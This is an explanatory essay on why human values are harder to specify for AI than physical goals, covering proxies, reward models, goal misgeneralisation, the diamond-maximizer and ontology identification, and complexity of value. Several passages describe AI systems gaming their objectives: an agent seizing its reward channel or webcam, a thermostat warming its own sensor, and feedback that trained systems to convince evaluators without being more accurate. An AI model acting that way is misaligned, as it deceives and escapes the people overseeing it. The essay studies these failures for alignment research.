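# Why human values are harder to specify than physical goals, and how simple proxies are learned in their place

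## What does it mean to specify a goal for a machine?

To specify a goal for a machine is to convey to it what its designers want it to do. Sometimes this is easy. For a chess program, a designer can write one line that counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of picking out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, which a designer can describe fairly precisely. For many other tasks, they write, people struggle to express what they intend mathematically. This problem belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Writers in the field often compare physical goals, such as making diamonds, with goals that depend on what people value, for which nobody has found a short definition. A household thermostat can introduce most of the terms needed for this comparison.

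### One thermostat, two goals

Suppose a host sets a thermostat to hold the living room at 20 degrees Celsius. The target is what the designer wants the system to bring about or recognise. Here it is a physical fact, that the air in the room is at 20 degrees. The thermostat responds to a sensor on the wall, turning the heater on when the sensor reads below 20 and off when it reads above. The reading is a proxy, something that has matched the target so far but is not the target itself. On an ordinary day the two agree to within a fraction of a degree, so nobody has a reason to distinguish them.

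Then someone puts a lamp under the sensor. The bulb warms the case by five degrees, so the sensor reads 20 when the air is at 15. The room settles near 15 while the display still shows 20. The proxy, the sensor's reading, no longer matches the target, the air temperature, but the host's goal is still clear. Anyone with a second thermometer can show that the room is at 15. The host can move the lamp, or fit several sensors around the room and use the median reading. Better measurement fixes the problem because the host can already state exactly what the sensor is meant to measure.

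Suppose the same thermostat is in a small hotel whose keeper wants the guests to be comfortable. Temperature is now a proxy for comfort, and the sensor reading is a proxy for temperature. When the lamp warms the sensor, the room again drops to 15 and the guests are cold. Moving the lamp brings the air back to 20, but this only partly fixes the problem. One guest has just come in from a run and wants the window open, while another is eighty and sits in a draught. Moving the lamp may also have made the room less comfortable for a guest who was reading beside it and liked its light and warmth. No second instrument can settle whether the guests are comfortable. The keeper can ask them, but their answers are also only evidence of comfort, and polite guests will often call a cold room fine.

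### Three ways to fix a goal

A specification is any way of fixing a system's goal. The most direct way is to define the goal, usually with a function that assigns numbers. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, so that a person can rank any two options, and transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). A reward function works step by step, giving a number to each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

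The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) works through a thermostat of this kind. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the system switches the heater at random. Over many trials it settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

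In the textbook, the reward depends on the temperature of the room, but a real device would have to compute the reward from its sensor. A device with an arm and a lamp could then warm the sensor and collect full reward in a freezing room. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) raises the same difficulty for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensors, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. The hotel keeper who tries to define comfort has this problem with every condition in the definition. Ranges for temperature and humidity are easy to write, but each one adds another proxy.

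A designer who cannot write the definition can supply examples or ratings instead. A system learns what counts as success from its training signal, which consists of labels, ratings or rewards. What it can learn depends on the features of each case, which are the properties its rule can use, such as the temperature, the hour or the number of people in the room. Demonstrations are one kind of example, but they work only for tasks that people can demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and asked which clip was better. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

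The remaining option is to give the system a rule for working out the goal. Rudner and Toner describe one version, inverse reward design, in which the system treats its written objective as one piece of evidence about what is good rather than as definitive. The number 20 on the dial is then a clue to what the host wanted on a winter evening in an ordinary room. If the reading climbs five degrees with the heater off, conditions no longer match the ones the host had in mind, and the device has reason to alert someone before it lets the room cool. Rudner and Toner report that this approach makes systems more cautious and more likely to seek correction. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from what people do. All such rules need an assumption about how behaviour or instructions reflect what people want, and the assumption can be wrong. For example, if a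 keeper turns the heating down to save money, that is poor evidence of what the guests find comfortable.

### How people's choices become a training signal

Reward models, which predict which of two outputs people will prefer, are usually trained on comparisons like those in the backflip experiment. For a chatbot, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model, commonly a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between the scores into a probability: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts who wins.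 Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model then scores the language model's new answers in place of people, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A reward model stands in for human judges because reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to watch all of it would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgments on less than 1 per cent of their agents' interactions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for chatbots, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed, according to Lambert. This method is now one part of a longer training process that also uses rewards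 from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics.

Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective, and the formula shows one reason why. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. More generally, Zeng and colleagues note that no single reward function fits a set of comparisons best. This ambiguity is harmless when it shifts every score equally, but it matters more for outputs unlike any that people compared, because the data do little to determine their scores. If a hotel keeper trained a reward model on guests' comparisons of winter evenings, the model would also score August nights, even though the guests had never compared them.

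### A wrong signal, and a wrong lesson from a right one

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, using a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer has in mind, in this case that the mug arrives in good time and nothing breaks. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does in use. A system can go wrong because the design doesn't capture the ideal or because the behaviour doesn't match the design. Writers often treat these failures as one, though their causes and remedies differ.

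In a failure of the signal, the designer writes or rewards the wrong thing. Suppose the hotel keeper scores each evening by the number of complaints at the front desk. Guests who are cold but don't complain count as comfortable, so some training cases get the wrong score, and a system that fits the scores perfectly has learned to keep complaints down. Rudner and Toner describe a real case, an Amazon tool for rating job applicants. It was trained on the résumés of people the company had hired, so it rated applicants by their similarity to past hires and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". More data of the same kind would only have made it better at picking applicants who resembled past hires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the common name for this failure, goal misspecification. Its example is an experiment in which feedback on answers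 made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

The other failure can occur even when every score is right. Suppose the guests are frank, but the keeper records only their comparisons of January evenings, and in every pair the warmer room was also the more comfortable one. Both "prefer the more comfortable room" and "prefer the warmer room" fit this record perfectly. A system that has learned the second rule will run the heating in August. This failure comes from a change of distribution, which means that the mix of conditions the system meets in use differs from the mix in training.

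*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that when two rules fit the data equally well, which one a machine learns depends on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts, and on its inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Theorists often consider a bias toward rules with a short description length, the number of bits in the shortest program or message that states the rule (also called Kolmogorov complexity). "Prefer the warmer room" takes one comparison of two numbers, while a program for comfort would have to deal with clothing, age, draughts, sleep and much else. However, description length depends on what the programming language already contains, and in a language with a built-in term for comfort, the two rules would be about equally short.

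Langosco, Koch and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. The reward was correct, but in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result, with no change to the reward. Those levels served as disambiguating examples, training cases in which the target and the proxy give different answers, as a few August evenings would for the hotel.

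This failure, goal misgeneralisation, also differs from incompetence. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was incompetence. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed the partner, and it kept losing points even though it could observe its own score. It did worse than an agent moving at random usually would.

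The two failures can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, and they can be hard to separate. In CoinRun the reward is a line of code, so anyone can check what reward it would have given in a level the agent never saw, but human ratings can't be checked this way. The fault lay in the signal if the keeper's specification was "whatever guests prefer in January", but if it was "whatever guests would prefer in any month", the signal was right and the system drew the wrong lesson from it. *Outer vs inner misalignment*, an essay whose title uses two other common names for these failures, proposes sorting cases by whether their main cause is incorrect training rewards or inductive biases. A simpler test is whether any training case had a wrong label or reward. By that test, the complaints at the front desk were a wrong signal and the January ratings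 were a right one.

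## How hard is it to specify a simple physical goal?

The hotel keeper could not define comfort. Writers on AI alignment use a thought experiment about making diamond, which can be defined, to see how much of the difficulty a definition removes. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an article on the website Arbital, sets the task of writing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond.

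### A goal with a one-sentence definition

The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time carbon atoms spend bound this way.

This definition wrongly counts the central atom of neopentane, a gas whose molecule has one carbon atom joined to four others. But only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms qualifies, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so a machine that maximised the count would still make diamond. Yudkowsky accepts any crisp definition, as long as whatever scores highest on it is something people would regard as diamond. An early draft of his page failed this test because it specified "exactly three" carbon neighbours, which describes graphite, the material in pencils.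 A reader noticed the mistake, and changing the number to four fixed it.

A crisp goal avoids unforeseen maximums, in which the highest-scoring outcome is one the designers never imagined. It also avoids the difficulty posed by complexity of value, the thesis that no short, direct definition of a goal captures what people value. Unlimited computing power removes the need for shortcuts in prediction and planning. But a machine that is part of the world it changes must still allow for damage to its hardware, other agents that can predict it, and its power to rewrite its own goal. Yudkowsky also sets these problems aside in an "unreflective" version of the task, where the computer exchanges only inputs and outputs with the world and no similar agent exists. He considered this version still unsolved and thought its main remaining difficulty was probably ontology identification, the problem of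 finding the things a system's goal is about within the system's own model of the world.

### AIXI and the webcam

AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is the standard model of an agent with unlimited computing power. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and it outputs an action. Its hypotheses are computer programs that take in its actions and print predicted observations and rewards. It discards programs whose predictions fail and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the starting probability for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with the same weighting by program length. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI is uncomputable, so it serves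 as a theoretical standard rather than a design for a real agent.

To make AIXI maximise diamond instead of reward, a programmer needs a rule that takes any of these programs and returns the amount of diamond in the world it describes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* argues that no such general rule exists, because only the programs' inputs and outputs have a fixed meaning. A program that correctly predicts the webcam's next image may model every atom in the room, but nobody knows in what format. It might even simulate a universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. To measure the diamond, the rule would then have to find that civilisation, decode its thoughts and look for its concept of diamond.

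The programmer can still define a goal over the inputs, for example by scoring AIXI on how many pictures of diamonds arrive from its webcam. The agent could then score highly by building a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds. Like the thermostat that could warm its own sensor, the agent would be correctly pursuing the goal it was given, which depends only on the pictures. Giving rewards by hand has the same weakness. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, expects that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could take control of its reward channel.

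*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI beyond rewards to any continuous utility function and proves that an optimal policy exists. However, the agent still knows the world only as a history of actions and inputs. A programmer could define a history's utility as the amount of diamond it gives evidence for, but computing that amount would again require identifying diamonds in the programs.

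The programmer wants a goal about the causes of the inputs. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* describes a teacher who shows a system strawberries through a camera. The teacher means the object that caused the pixels, but the system could learn a concept of the pixels themselves. One suggestion on Arbital is to restrict the hypotheses to causal models, whose parts stand for things that affect one another. This helps because a programmer can refer to "the cause of this picture" in a causal model, but has no way to do so in an arbitrary program. However, the lens and the lighting also cause the picture, so the programmer still needs a way to single out the diamond.

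### An agent that knows only atoms

A more drastic restriction is to allow only hypotheses that the programmers can read. Arbital describes a thought experiment in which the programmers know about atoms but not nuclear physics. They build a version of AIXI in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms. The simulation represents each carbon atom as a type-6 object with a list of the atoms bound to it. Measuring the amount of diamond is then easy, because the program only has to count the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The thought experiment also gives the agent a ready-made rule for working out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

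In the real universe, the agent soon finds evidence of nuclei and quantum effects, but it can only consider hypotheses in which atoms have no smaller parts. The simplest one that fits the evidence is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside this computer. It is unclear what it would do in our universe, and there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds.

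Soares describes a milder design with a similar result. Programmers train a system on outcomes labelled by how much diamond they contain, and write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's first model of the world. This system is free to adopt a new model based on nuclear physics, but the tool may find no atoms in that model, in which case every outcome gets the same score.

Suppose the system gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9999 per cent, and gives the remaining one chance in a million to a world whose atoms have no parts. Plan A would make a million tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is true and nothing otherwise. Plan B would make one gram if atoms have no parts and nothing otherwise. The tool counts no diamond in the nuclear world, so plan A has an expected score of zero. Plan B has an expected score of a millionth of a gram, so the system chooses it. The system's near-certainty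 about nuclear physics makes no difference, because a possibility in which every outcome scores the same can't affect the choice. Arbital notes that an agent that considers only classical atoms is in an equivalent position, because giving zero probability to every universe made of quarks leads to the same behaviour as giving every outcome in those universes the same utility.

Programmers today could define diamond in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about these for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. Arbital also expects the problem to arise long before a system discovers new physics. A practical system would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would change these representations whenever it found more efficient ones. A tool that looked for diamonds in the old representation could stop working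 after such a change, even if the system had learned nothing new about matter.

### Carrying a goal over to a new model

People could still identify diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, because they took carbon atoms to be nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a goal when the model of the world changes, so that they still refer to the intended things. According to Arbital, nobody has a candidate formula for doing this, which is true for rich models, but a method for very small ones existed before Arbital did.

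de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, starts from a task much like the thermostat's. An agent has to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, and it knows classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If it then switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its goal may no longer have a meaning. De Blanc's proposal is to match each state of the new model with states of the old one, and to score the new state by the old states it matches. If φ is the matching and U the old utility function, the new utility function applies φ first and then U.

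The matching depends only on how the two models behave, and not on any labels that their states carry. De Blanc describes each model with tables of probabilities. For every action x, a table Tₓ gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state, and a table A gives the chance of each observation in each state. He looks for a matching φ from new states to old ones, and a second matching ψ from old to new, that let each model stand in for the other. An agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the method minimises

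Σₓ D(T₁ₓ ‖ ψT₀ₓφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ₓ ‖ φT₁ₓψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in the two observation terms, which makes the sizes incompatible. This version follows the paper's wording.)

De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent first models the corridor as four squares, then learns that there are five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several matchings, and the table shows the best one. The table's last column applies the same matching to a goal that de Blanc did not consider, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

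| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the intuitive answer that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. This case is easy because the agent can see the right end directly. The third square is harder because the goal has two equally natural readings. The method gives the full score to square 4, one step from the right end, and about half to square 3, the third square from the left. The programmer never considered which reading was right, so the result depends on the formula.

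De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it applies only to one class of models with a finite number of states, and that the computation becomes impractical for large ones. The method also needs both models written out as tables, so it would not help a programmer who can't read the new model. *What's a good ontology?* (2015), an essay on how models divide up the world, describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt.

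Even with a perfect method of rebinding, the old goal would not cover some cases. For example, carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, so a programmer who didn't know about neutrons could not have said whether it counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it by allowing "any number of neutrons", but only someone who already knows about neutrons could write that. Whether carbon-14 counts could affect what the machine does, because carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, and a diamond made of it would lose half its carbon in about 5,700 years. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that stays open even when people agree on all the facts about chimpanzee brains. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to extend goals to new situations, said in episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022) that it isn't clear what to do after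 some extreme changes of model.

### Are diamonds any easier than values?

Several readers of the Arbital pages doubted that the diamond example shows much. In a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano, the first author of the backflip experiment, was sceptical that making diamonds was much easier than "what we really care about". In a similar comment on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reader argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, people would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of that goal.

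A commenter on Arbital's page about ontology identification argues that the whole problem arises from using diamonds as the example. In the commenter's view, diamonds are so easy to define that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and mark the diamonds in it, an approach that clearly fails for values and almost as clearly for diamonds. The commenter argues that a system that had learned from its observations what a word refers to could use the same learning method again after its model of physics changed.

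This objection is strong against the agent that knows only atoms. That agent fails because its programmers tied the goal to the lowest level of a model that turned out to be wrong. People rarely define what they value at that level, and *Embedded Agency* gives this as the reason they can keep their values when physics changes. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that ontology identification is several problems of unequal difficulty. The easier ones have a bridge law, a rule that links a term in one theory to a term in another, as physics links heat to the motion of molecules. One such rule defines a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Soares himself saw promise in having a system keep its labelled examples and reinterpret them whenever its model improved, although he said the idea was not yet close to a formal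 method.

The objection is weaker against AIXI and its webcam, because a system that learns about diamonds from observations still has to end up with a goal about diamonds and not about the observations. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, by the researcher Alex Turner, later addressed the same problem and proposed to do without a written definition. Turner's system, which nobody has built, would be a robot trained to imitate people who walk towards diamonds and then rewarded for approaching diamonds itself. Soares, writing as So8res, replied that such a system would probably learn things that merely went along with diamonds in training, and that if it pursued these to the limit it would fill the universe with something else.

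The claim that diamonds are hardly easier to specify than values is about half right. Getting a system to pursue diamonds as represented in a model it has learned may be as hard as getting it to pursue anything else. But checking the result is much easier, because a chemist can test whether a material is diamond without knowing anything about the machine that made it. If a specification said that each carbon atom in a diamond bonds to exactly three others, anyone who knew the structure of diamond would see that the number should be four. A similar mistake in a specification of comfort could not be found by checking a textbook.

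All goals about the outside world share one difficulty, which is linking the goal to the world. A system has access to the world only through its inputs and a model that it has largely learned for itself. The link has to pick out, in that model, the thing the designers meant rather than the inputs that thing produces, and keep picking out the same thing as the model changes. Neither a one-sentence definition nor unlimited computing power supplies this link. The chess program in the previous section doesn't need it, because the board is a data structure that the designer wrote, and the program can look up whether it has won. AIXI doesn't need it either while its goal is its own reward. Goals about diamonds, room temperature and the comfort of hotel guests all need it. They differ in how much the designers still have to decide once the link is in place, which for diamonds is little more than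 whether to count carbon-14.

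## What makes human values harder to specify than a physical goal?

Designers have much more to decide when they build a machine to serve human values than when they build one to make diamonds. Yudkowsky (2007) illustrates this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary machine that can bring about almost any outcome its user can describe.

### A wish and its patches

The machine, called the Outcome Pump, resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100. The pump has only 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English.

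The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, can't go in after her. The user holds up her photograph, has the pump match it to her body, and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump has a button for users who regret a wish, but it also makes any future in which someone presses that button extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on the user and prevents them from pressing it.

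An obvious patch is to forbid explosions, by ruling out futures in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. The mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wanted her to live, and neither version of the wish mentioned that. Arranged as successive patches, the essay's examples continue like this:

| What the wish now requires | An outcome that satisfies it | What the user also cared about |
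|---|---|---|
| She is outside and the building hasn't exploded | She falls from a window and dies | Her life |
| She is also alive | She has terrible burns | Her health |
| She is also unhurt | A giant purple monster seizes her and carries her out | Her peace of mind |
| She is also calm | A wormhole drops her on a desert island | Her contact with family and friends |
| She is also back with her family | The family dog dies fetching help | Other lives |

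Most people would accept the death of the dog, though they would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky then asks whether they would accept the death of a convicted murderer, the deaths of two, or the loss of every existing copy of a Bach fugue, and whether their answers would change if the mother had only eighteen months to live. Few users could have ranked these outcomes before making the wish.

A firefighter told to "get my mother out of the building" needs none of the patches, because they share the values that the instruction leaves out and would never think of blowing up the building. The user doesn't think of it either, and so doesn't forbid it. Each patch records how the user would judge one particular outcome, and a complete set would record how the user would judge every possible future. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

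This conclusion depends on the pump's power, because the more outcomes a machine can reach, the more of its user's values the specification has to include. If a rescue robot can only climb a ladder and carry someone down, a short list of precautions might cover everything it can do.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface saying that the essay's point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning their description length. This complexity affects how much designers would have to convey to make a machine want what people want, but it doesn't limit what the machine could know. He thought people were citing the essay as a claim that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand or predict human values, which he calls obviously false. He also notes that the pump isn't an AI. Whether language models that understand people weaken the larger argument is a separate dispute.

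### Many values and no known formula

The thesis behind the story, called complexity of value, is that no short, direct definition of a goal captures what people value. Under this thesis, an indirect rule that tells a machine to find out what people want could still be short. Arbital calls such a rule a "meta" solution.

The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent machine could pursue almost any goal, such as making paperclips. Complexity of value adds that human values have no short specification. If one line of code could define goodness, the orthogonality thesis might still be true, but designers could simply write that line. Arbital supports complexity of value by claiming that human values are intrinsically complex and incompressible. It also cites fragility of value, the claim that a small error in the specification can lose most of the value.

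Intrinsic complexity means that what people value consists of many independent facts. Arbital's main illustration is the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, justice, achievement, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the list as one of the most comprehensive of its kind and says that almost any philosopher who has addressed what has intrinsic value would find their own answer in it. Yet the list has no entry for wilderness or animal species, which many people now value for their own sake.

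A long list of values could still be simple if one value explained the rest. Hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill hold that only pleasure is good in itself, so freedom and friendship are good because they bring pleasure. Arbital argues that this seems plausible only while a machine has little influence. A weak machine with the goal of making people happy might well give them more freedom. A powerful one would have more effective methods, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and no reason to preserve freedom. Anyone who objects to that world seems to value something besides happiness.

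The encyclopedia describes an older argument by G. E. Moore, who compared a world containing only pleasure with one containing slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities. He thought it absurd to prefer the first world. A committed hedonist can reject the intuition behind both arguments, but most philosophers who have written on the subject have not been hedonists.

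Hedonists would also have trouble specifying their values. Arbital describes someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. When told that relationships should be real, it asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the earlier answers didn't imply. A hedonist might accept the wire, but would still have to say which physical processes count as pleasure and whether the learning programs have any. Arbital calls this a very bad example that may still give a useful intuition, and concedes that nobody can establish the thesis without first settling what makes something right.

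Frankena's list takes only a few lines of English because English speakers already know what its words mean. According to Arbital, the list would not fit on a page of Python, because a programmer would have to define friendship and beauty from scratch.

Facts that look independent can still come from a short rule. The first million digits of pi show no obvious pattern, yet a few lines of code can print them. Incompressibility is the claim that no such rule generates human values. Arbital supports it with a counting argument, which Mayr (2025) proves in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1 descriptions shorter than m bits, each of which produces at most one string. The fraction of n-bit strings with a description shorter than m bits is therefore below 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ.

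For example, there are eight three-bit strings but only seven shorter descriptions, counting the empty one, so at least one string can't be shortened. By the same reasoning, fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than 1 in 512 by ten bits or more. Arbital applies the 1 in 1,024 figure to strings of 1,000 bytes shortened to 990, but ten bytes are 80 bits, so the correct limit is 1 in 2⁷⁹, or about one in 600 billion trillion.

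However, this limit applies to strings chosen at random. Mayr points out that the images, videos and documents people use every day are extremely compressible, because people aren't interested in random noise. Human values came from evolution, culture and learning, any of which could have left a pattern. No general test could settle whether those values have a short description, since Mayr also proves that no program can compute the length of the shortest description of every string. The counting argument does show that short descriptions are scarce, so someone who proposes an elegant formula for human values has to give a reason to expect it to work. Arbital concedes that no single demonstration rules out all such formulas, but points to disappointing attempts, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reduce all human value to better compression of what the senses take in.

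The description of human values may be somewhat compressible. People care about far more than their actions can show, so a machine has to predict most of their values from a small sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx argues that values have a structure that makes this possible. For example, a person who values health and learns that a food is harmful will usually come to value avoiding it. Links like this shorten the description of whatever people value as a means to something else, but they help less with Frankena's list, which contains things people value for their own sake.

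### Caring about things nobody sees

Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values concern things people infer, rather than what they see and hear. In the example given, a machine shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If no picture shows it, the person ranks the two worlds about equally. If a few pictures, probably taken from news broadcasts, show mass graves, the person ranks that world low, and the machine may learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

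Such things are called latent variables. Wentworth models a person as an agent that acts to maximise expected utility, where the inputs to the utility function are mostly latent variables in the agent's own model of the world. The agent can estimate its utility but may never learn the true value. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. People also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their choices can't reveal how much they care. Some latent variables may not correspond to anything real. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what a helpful machine should do about that if ghosts don't exist.

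The pointers problem is to identify what the latent variables in a person's model of the world correspond to, either in the world itself or in another model of it. A machine that adopted the person's model would make bad predictions wherever the person was mistaken. If the machine used its own model instead, that model might not contain the things the person cares about.

Diamonds raise part of this problem, since people infer carbon bonds too. Wentworth thinks the hard part is the pointing, not the values. But diamond is a regular pattern in matter that a good model of the world would probably contain, as Wentworth suggests for trees, and chemists have written down its definition. The variables behind a person's values are part of a model in that person's head, which nobody else can read and the person can only partly describe.

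### New cases and changing minds

For most of history, people whose brains stopped working soon died, so nobody had to decide whether a living body mattered without a working mind. Then medicine made it possible to keep such a body alive. Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman, suffered severe brain damage in 1990 and lived for fifteen years with a feeding tube, while her husband fought her parents in a long court battle over whether to remove it. In *Terri Schiavo*, an essay on the case, George describes a basic division in end-of-life debates between people who hold that every human life has equal worth whatever its condition and those who distinguish the life of a person from "mere biological human life".

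A brain scan could show how much damage Terri Schiavo had suffered, but not whether it was right to remove her feeding tube. Older judgements about killing and letting die offered little help because they came from cases in which body and mind failed together. People now had to ask what a person is, and how much weight to give to wishes that someone can no longer express. A specification written before such cases arose would probably have left these questions out.

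In the Schiavo case, deciding what counts as a person was a large part of the moral question. Defining diamond raises a similar borderline case, carbon-14, but nobody is wronged if it counts as carbon.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about values, and their values can change. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) recalls that racial segregation on buses was within living memory, and suggests that people may one day look back with similar horror on keeping chimpanzees in cages. A machine that permanently pursued the majority values of an earlier century would have preserved practices that most people now condemn. Designers therefore have to decide whose values count, from what date, and what the machine should do when people's values conflict. A goal of making diamonds requires none of these decisions, because people who disagree about whether diamonds are beautiful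 can still agree on how many there are.

Machines learn complicated facts very well, so complexity alone can't explain why human values are hard to specify. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, last updated 2025) explains the difference between learning facts and learning values by saying that "reality hits back" at a wrong belief. A system that believes a cold room is warm will make bad predictions, and training can use the errors to correct it. A system with the wrong goal can still predict everything correctly, and its goal causes no error as long as it agrees with the intended goal in the cases people test.

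Arbital adds that learning facts has a simple core, which is roughly to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. Humans evolved to answer questions such as where to find fruit and which snakes are poisonous, and this gave them enough of that core to discover general relativity. According to the complexity thesis, values have no such core, so a machine that judges many moral questions well may still fail on an unfamiliar one.

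*AGI Ruin* supports this with the history of human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and people became able to land on the Moon, but they did not adopt spreading their genes as their goal. This is good evidence that a process which selects for a goal can fail to instil it. It is weaker evidence that values are a special case, because the goal of spreading one's genes can be stated in one sentence. The same argument would apply to a machine trained to want diamonds. However, a laboratory test can expose a mistake about diamonds, while correcting a mistake about values depends on people noticing it and reporting it accurately.

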